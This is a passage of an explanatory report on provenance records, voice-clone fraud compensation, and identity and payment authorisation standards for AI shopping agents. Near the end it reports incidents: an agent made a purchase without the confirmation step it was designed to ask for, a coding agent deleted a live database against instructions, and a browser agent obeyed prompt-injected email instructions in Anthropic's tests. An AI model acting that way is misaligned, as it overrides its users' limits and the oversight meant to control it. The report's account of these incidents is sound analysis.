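Phone calls are especially difficult to watermark. Rabhi and colleagues point out that AudioSeal and three similar systems need more than a second of audio at a time and higher sound quality than phone lines carry. CallShield works on 40-millisecond pieces, but it marks the speech of genuine callers rather than synthetic voices. A criminal would not watermark his own synthetic voice, so the company that makes the voice software has to do it.

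Watermark detection works only if criminals use software whose maker adds the watermark. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can often switch it off, and heavy editing can remove it from other output. A watermark is therefore good evidence that a generator made the content, but its absence is little evidence that the content is real.

### Who attaches a record, and who shows it

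Phones could spread Content Credentials much faster than professional cameras. Leica sold the first camera with them in 2023. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, attaches them to every photograph taken with its camera app, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 attaches them to pictures edited with its AI tools. OpenAI has attached them to AI-generated images since 2024, and Google announced in May 2025 that it had watermarked more than 10 billion items with SynthID.

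Social platforms have done less. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The publication Indicator ran a larger test that year, posting more than 500 AI-made images and videos on several major platforms, which labelled about 30% of them.

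Neither test measures coverage across all media, but it must be low, because most cameras and phones in use still attach no record and platforms often discard the records that do exist.

When few genuine pictures have a record, a missing one is nearly worthless as a warning. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pictures, 100 are deceptive fakes with no record and the other 9,900 are genuine. If 2% of the genuine pictures have a record, 9,702 of them lack one, and a picture without a record has a 1.02% chance of being fake, compared with 1% for any picture in the set. If 95% of the genuine pictures had a record, only 495 would lack one, and the chance would rise to about 17%, so most pictures without a record would still be genuine.

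For now, Content Credentials are more useful to someone who wants to prove that a picture is real. A newspaper can check the record in Ines's file before publishing it, even if that record would not survive on social media. This requires only a camera and an editing program that support the credentials, and one interested buyer, so it avoids much of the problem of everyone waiting for others to adopt the system first.

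### Privacy

Human rights groups such as WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, have warned that records of origin could endanger the people filming. If Ines filmed police beating a protester, the time, place and camera model might be enough to identify her. She could leave the record out, but if platforms and newspapers come to distrust media without one, people who need anonymity will find it harder to be believed.

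The standard's supporters reply that a record doesn't have to contain a name or a location, and that an editor can remove sensitive details while leaving the rest checkable. The certificate can identify the type of camera rather than its owner. Google designed the Pixel 10 to use a different key for each picture, so that nobody can use the signatures to link two photographs to the same phone.

This answers the technical part of the objection fairly well, but a government could still require names, and an app could still include a location by default. It also doesn't help people who can't safely sign anything. Platforms can probably protect them best by not treating a missing record as a sign of dishonesty, which the arithmetic above supports for other reasons.

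### Labelling laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires those who make AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that a machine can detect it. Those who use AI to produce a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

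The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add the marks, without changing the date for disclosing deepfakes.

California law deals more directly with the point where Ines's record disappears. The state's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. Legislators delayed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any standard-format provenance data they find, and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add a record of origin to what they capture.

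The hidden disclosure will not stop a criminal who uses a model that doesn't add it. The duty on platforms may matter more, because it requires them to keep and show records that honest people have already attached.

US federal rules for AI calls are less advanced. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a proposed rule with almost the same title as the February ruling, would require callers to disclose AI-generated voices. But Ramer reported in June 2025 that the agency had since shown signs of loosening its regulations.

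In October 2025, the FCC sought comment on a newer plan, for verified caller names. According to its draft, *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), the databases that now supply names are reportedly unreliable, and callers can manipulate them. Under the plan, the company where a call starts would verify the caller's name, and carriers that bring in foreign calls would have to mark them as foreign. In May 2026, the FCC still described the name requirement as a proposal.

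Such a rule might have helped in New Hampshire. If Lingo had sent a verified caller name, voters would have heard Biden's voice but seen the name Life Corporation or Voice Broadcasting on their screens. But Lingo would have had to check the name more carefully than it checked the number.

### Repaying people who were deceived

Someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending money has authorised the payment herself, so the laws that protect victims of stolen cards usually don't cover her. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people deceived in this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator's rule covers bank transfers within Britain by consumers, charities and very small businesses. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five working days and can then recover half from the bank that received the money.

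For example, suppose a woman sends £6,000 after a call in what sounds like her son's voice. Her bank may deduct up to £100, so it refunds at least £5,900. If it deducts the full £100, her bank and the bank that received the money each pay £2,950. Her bank can refuse the refund if she was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable, but being fooled by a convincing voice would rarely count as gross negligence.

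Making the receiving bank pay was the more important change. That bank opened the criminal's account and may notice money arriving and leaving within minutes, but it previously had little to lose. A similar liability shift persuaded shops to buy chip terminals, but here both banks pay, and neither can avoid the cost simply by installing new equipment.

The rule has helped victims. In its first nine months, banks returned 88% of the money lost in the cases it covers, according to the regulator. It has not yet produced a lasting fall in fraud. Business Quarter reported that British losses to authorised push payment fraud, the category that includes these scams, rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026. Customers may have become careless once banks covered their losses, as some critics expected, but criminals' better tools or a few large cases could also explain the rise. The phone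 companies and social platforms that carry the scams pay nothing under the rule.

Singapore does make phone companies pay in some cases. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, banks must, for instance, delay risky transactions for 12 hours after a customer sets up a new security token, and phone companies must block text messages from unauthorised senders. A bank that fails in any of its duties bears the whole loss. If only the phone company fails, it pays. If neither fails, the customer bears the loss.

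The framework covers phishing in which the thief uses stolen login details to take the money, but not payments the customer makes herself, so the woman in the British example would get nothing under it. Scam losses in Singapore fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million. That total includes many scams outside the framework, and Singapore had introduced other measures, so the framework accounts for at most part of the fall.

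The United States has no general rule like Britain's or Singapore's for compensating people tricked into making payments. In July 2026, the heads of the Treasury, the FCC and the FTC and the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision held the first meeting of a working group on payment fraud, which leaders of phone and social media companies also attended (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). The British rule doesn't require either type of company to compensate victims. Of the two, Singapore's can require only phone companies to pay.

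## AI agents acting for people

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task for someone, such as booking a hotel or ringing a restaurant, with little supervision. A shop dealing with an agent needs to know which agent it is, whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* sets out much the same three questions. Call signing and DMARC help identify the sender, but neither shows the receiver what a customer has asked for.

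### One purchase

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to buy a desk lamp for no more than $60. The agent runs on the servers of a company called Quill, and it orders a $240 lamp from an online shop called Harbour.

If Quill signs the agent's request, Harbour can confirm that the request came from Quill and not from a thief's program using Quill's name. But Harbour still can't tell whether the instructions came from Ruth or from someone who had broken into her Quill account. Even if Harbour could confirm that Ruth gave them, it wouldn't know about her $60 limit.

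Many people avoid these questions by giving the agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, calls this a common pattern. If Ruth did this, Harbour's records would show that she bought the lamp herself. She would have trouble proving otherwise, as did the British cardholders whose banks had a record of a correct PIN.

### Signed web requests

An honest agent can identify itself in a line of text sent with each web request, but anyone can send the same line. Some operators also publish the internet addresses their agents use. This works poorly when an operator rents servers from a cloud company, because many customers share the company's addresses.

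Web Bot Auth uses a signature instead. The draft IETF standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes it. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

Quill first makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its own website. When Ruth's agent contacts Harbour, Quill's software uses the secret key to sign a few details, and adds lines like these to the request:

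```
Signature-Agent: sig="https://quill.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796126400; expires=1796126460;
    keyid="..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:...:
```

"@authority" stands for Harbour's domain name. The two long numbers are the times when the signature starts and expires, here noon GMT on 1 December 2026 and one minute later. Harbour fetches the key from quill.example, checks the signature and keeps the key for later requests. Cloudflare or a similar company can do this for Harbour. As with DKIM, no third party has to issue a certificate.

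The signature in this example covers the shop but not the order. Anyone who copied the signature could use it to order something else from Harbour until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about one minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. Quill can also sign the page address and a fingerprint of the order, but the draft does not require this. If a thief steals Quill's secret key, Quill can only remove the matching public key from its website and wait for shops to refresh their copies.

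Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave delegation to other standards. If Ruth's agent works through another company's web browser, the agent and the browser can both sign the request, but the browser's signature does not show that the agent authorised the browser to act.

The working group was due to finish its main specifications by 30 April 2026, but they were still drafts in September. Cloudflare already checks the signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. No published figure seems to exist for the share of agent requests that are signed. Meunier and Major write only that most web requests have no signature.

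Often-quoted traffic figures are little help in measuring how much people use AI agents to act for them. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) puts non-human traffic at more than half of the total. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) explains that this figure counts only requests for web pages themselves, and that the non-human share of all requests was 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Both figures include search engines and programs collecting text to train AI, which don't buy things for people.

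### Payment schemes

Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature, but Visa approves the agents. Shops check agents against Visa's directory, according to *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* by Eco, a payments company. Quill's agent can also send information that helps Harbour recognise Ruth as an existing customer.

Visa's *From bot to buyer* points out that an agent's purchase often resembles the behaviour that older fraud systems block. Shops therefore have a reason to check an agent's identity, because recognising the agent can help them avoid refusing a genuine customer.

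Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. The service gives Ruth's agent, Quill, a token that replaces her card number and identifies both the agent and the card. In its announcement, carried by FF News, Mastercard promised that customers will control what an agent may buy. If Ruth stops trusting Quill, she can cancel its token in her bank's app without affecting her other agents, according to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*.

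Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) concentrates on what Ruth has allowed. Its first version, from September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If Ruth is present, the agent chooses a lamp, Harbour signs the contents and price of the order, and Ruth approves it on her phone, which adds her signature. If she will be away, she signs her instructions beforehand. A much simplified version could look like this:

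```
{ "buy": "one desk lamp",
  "maximum": "60.00 USD",
  "expires": "2026-12-11",
  "signature": "..." }
```

The agent has to present this mandate with its order, and software can reject an order for the $240 lamp because the price exceeds the maximum. The card network and the bank receive another mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether Ruth was present.

Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the customer is away. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

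Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, announced in March 2026. It links the customer's identity, her instructions and the result in one record that everyone can consult in a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Mastercard's chief digital officer asks in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) how people can know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked and nothing more. They can use a signed record to check that the agent kept to a price or a date, but not that a $59 lamp is the "nice lamp to read by" that Ruth asked for.

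Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords. According to the alliance, people from Mastercard and Visa chair its group on agent payments, and people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another on how users delegate tasks to agents. NIST said in August 2026 that FIDO's work on tying agents' credentials to users was still in its early phases.

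| | Web Bot Auth | Visa's protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the credential | Agent's operator | Visa approves the agent, and its operator signs | Mastercard issues the token | Customer signs the mandate |
| Who checks it | Website, or a company acting for it | Shop, or a company acting for it | Mastercard and the customer's bank | Shop, card network and bank |
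| Who pays if the agent errs | Not covered | Depends on card rules | Depends on card rules | Depends on the payment method |
| Known use | Cloudflare checks signatures, and OpenAI's agent signs | Hundreds of purchases by December 2025 | Live payments in Europe, Australia and New Zealand by April 2026 | Version 0.2 released in April 2026 |

Visa itself announced its figure, as a sign that the system worked. For Mastercard, ATXP's *Verifiable Intent* reports a March 2026 payment with the bank Santander, which it describes as Europe's first live payment by an AI agent from start to finish. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports the transactions in Australia and New Zealand. These transactions show that the systems can complete a payment, but there are too few to show any effect on fraud.

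### Who pays for the $240 lamp

Agent Pay follows Mastercard's ordinary rules for tokens, according to Eco. The customer's bank bears the loss from fraud if the token was valid and the payment stayed within its limits, and the customer can still dispute the charge. The rule on fraud losses doesn't cover the wrong lamp that Ruth's agent bought, because nobody committed fraud.

If Ruth had signed a mandate with a $60 limit and Harbour had accepted $240, she could use the record to show that the payment broke her instructions. Without a mandate, Harbour could reply that it had delivered what her agent ordered. Ruth would then have to raise the matter with Quill or persuade Harbour to take the lamp back.

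It is also unclear how Regulation E, the US federal rule on debit cards and bank transfers, applies to software, since it was written for people. Under the rule, a payment generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told her bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Trusted Agents' *The checkout page is gone*, a newsletter article, reports that the British, American and EU regulators it examined had issued no binding guidance on disputed purchases by agents. By contrast, the liability shift for chip cards made clear who would pay for fraud committed with a copied magnetic stripe.

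### The right agent, the wrong action

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery and other charges, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before completing a purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. Requiring Fowler's signature on the order would have prevented the purchase, but checking his identity or the agent's would not have, because he was a real customer using the agent he had chosen.

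Payment limits do not cover agents that do other work. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He had told it to make no changes, but it still had the access to delete data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones, which protects live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

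An outsider can also give an agent instructions by hiding them in a web page or email that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a browser agent with 123 such attacks. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new protections and 11.2% afterwards. In one test, the agent followed instructions in an email to delete the user's messages, supposedly for security reasons, without checking with the user.

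By November 2025, Anthropic had reduced attackers' success rate to about 1% with a newer model, though in a different test. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can send the same email to many people. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes, and each resulting request could have a valid signature from the right agent.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) treats these two problems separately. Its definition of a control incident covers significant actions that break an operator's limits without instruction from the operator or an attacker. The Replit deletion seems to fit, but an action caused by a malicious email would not. A company needs to guard against both problems, and signing the agent's requests doesn't prevent either one.

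### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is working on how organisations can control what their agents do. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to connect that action to the person who approved it. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

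In NIST's view, each agent should have its own identifier, linked to the user or system that operates it, and narrow permissions that expire quickly. Alder, the firm from the earlier examples, could let an agent read this month's invoices for one hour instead of giving it an accountant's password. Many companies already use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an account, and could extend it to agents.

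Alder could also have someone approve each step, but people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. NIST compares this with attacks in which a thief sends login requests to someone's phone until the owner accepts one. It might work better to have the person approve a plan once, and ask again only before the agent departs from it.

Such fine limits are hard to put into practice. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that people and agents expect detailed control from systems that are still maturing. Agents can also pass work to other agents. South treats these chains of delegation as a separate problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. If Alder's agent may read invoices but not pay them, any agent it passes work to should be allowed to do no more than that.

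The project's first stage covers only agents inside organisations. Booth and colleagues leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, which would include Ruth's agent when it visits Harbour. The planned result is a practice guide, and NIST issues no credentials and sets no liability rules. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), the project was still collecting comments in November 2026. NIST had by then published a summary of the responses and, in October, the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

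### Identifiers for AI systems

A shop may want to know more about an agent than its operator's name. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information about that system. They compare this with aircraft, where investigators need to know about both a particular Boeing 747 and the model in general.

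If Ruth's agent had such an identifier, Harbour could look up whether the system had passed a safety test and whom to contact if it malfunctioned. After an incident, an investigator could find out whether other instances of the same system had behaved the same way.

Someone would have to check the entries, because a false or outdated one would mislead everyone who relied on it, much as a false A-level attestation does on a phone call. Chan and colleagues suggest that shops and other organisations could create demand for identifiers by favouring AI systems that have them. They think identifiers are most justified for systems that can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people. Restricting identifiers to those uses would also limit how much they reveal about ordinary conversations.

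### Personhood credentials

A forum or a ticket seller may not care which agent it is dealing with, as long as one person can't pose as thousands. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler and colleagues propose a credential for this purpose, which proves its holder is a person without revealing their name.

Ruth would first show an issuer, perhaps a government office, that she is a real person. The issuer gives her one credential, which she stores on her phone, and refuses her a second. When she joins a forum, her phone proves that she holds a valid credential and creates a pseudonym for that forum. She gets the same pseudonym if she tries to open another account there, so the forum can limit her to one account. On a different website, she gets a different pseudonym. Even if the websites and the issuer compared records, the credential would not let them link her accounts.

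The credential does not show that Ruth typed a message herself. She could let an agent use it, and Adler and colleagues see this as a benefit because the agent could then prove that it acts for a person. She could also sell it. But someone who wanted 10,000 forum accounts would need about 10,000 people's credentials, which would cost $200,000 at a hypothetical price of $20 each, whereas software can create ordinary accounts for very little.

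### Exclusion, surveillance and gatekeepers

People who have no identity documents or smartphone, or who do not trust any issuer, would lose access if websites demanded a personhood credential for everything. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers that check people in different ways, and keeping ways to use a service without a credential. This makes exclusion less likely but weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a forum accepts five issuers that do not share records, one person could open five accounts.

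Adler and colleagues' main reply to concerns about surveillance is that an issuer cannot see where people use the credential. That stops the issuer from tracking Ruth through it, but a website can still ask for her name or track her in other ways. The check people go through to get a credential can also be intrusive. The company behind World, a large existing system of this kind, scans people's irises. In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected there without valid consent. Adler and colleagues say that a personhood credential does not have to use biometrics.

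Web Bot Auth raises fewer privacy problems if the key belongs to Quill rather than Ruth. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to one person, because websites could use them to track that person. Payment schemes cannot conceal the customer's identity as fully, because her bank has to know whose money to take. A signed record of her instructions could also reveal more about her than an ordinary receipt would.

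The objection about gatekeepers applies to most of these systems. Visa decides which agents it approves, and Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* states that Cloudflare manually approves the programs on its list of verified bots. Botcrawl, a small site that tracks web crawlers, objects that many bots are never submitted for approval, so a website can infer little from a bot's absence from the list. PaymentsJournal notes that donating AP2 also helps Google stay at the centre of agent payments.

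Meunier and Major answer that anyone with a web address can publish a key without first asking a website or a card network. They add that an unsigned request is not evidence of bad intent, and that their draft gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Websites can still treat them differently, and may give little weight to a new company's valid signature until the company is well known.

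Identifying an agent also makes it easier to block. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and argued that such agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer. It also accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising, which an agent can ignore. A signature would have shown whose agent it was, but the companies would still have needed to resolve whether Amazon had to let it in.
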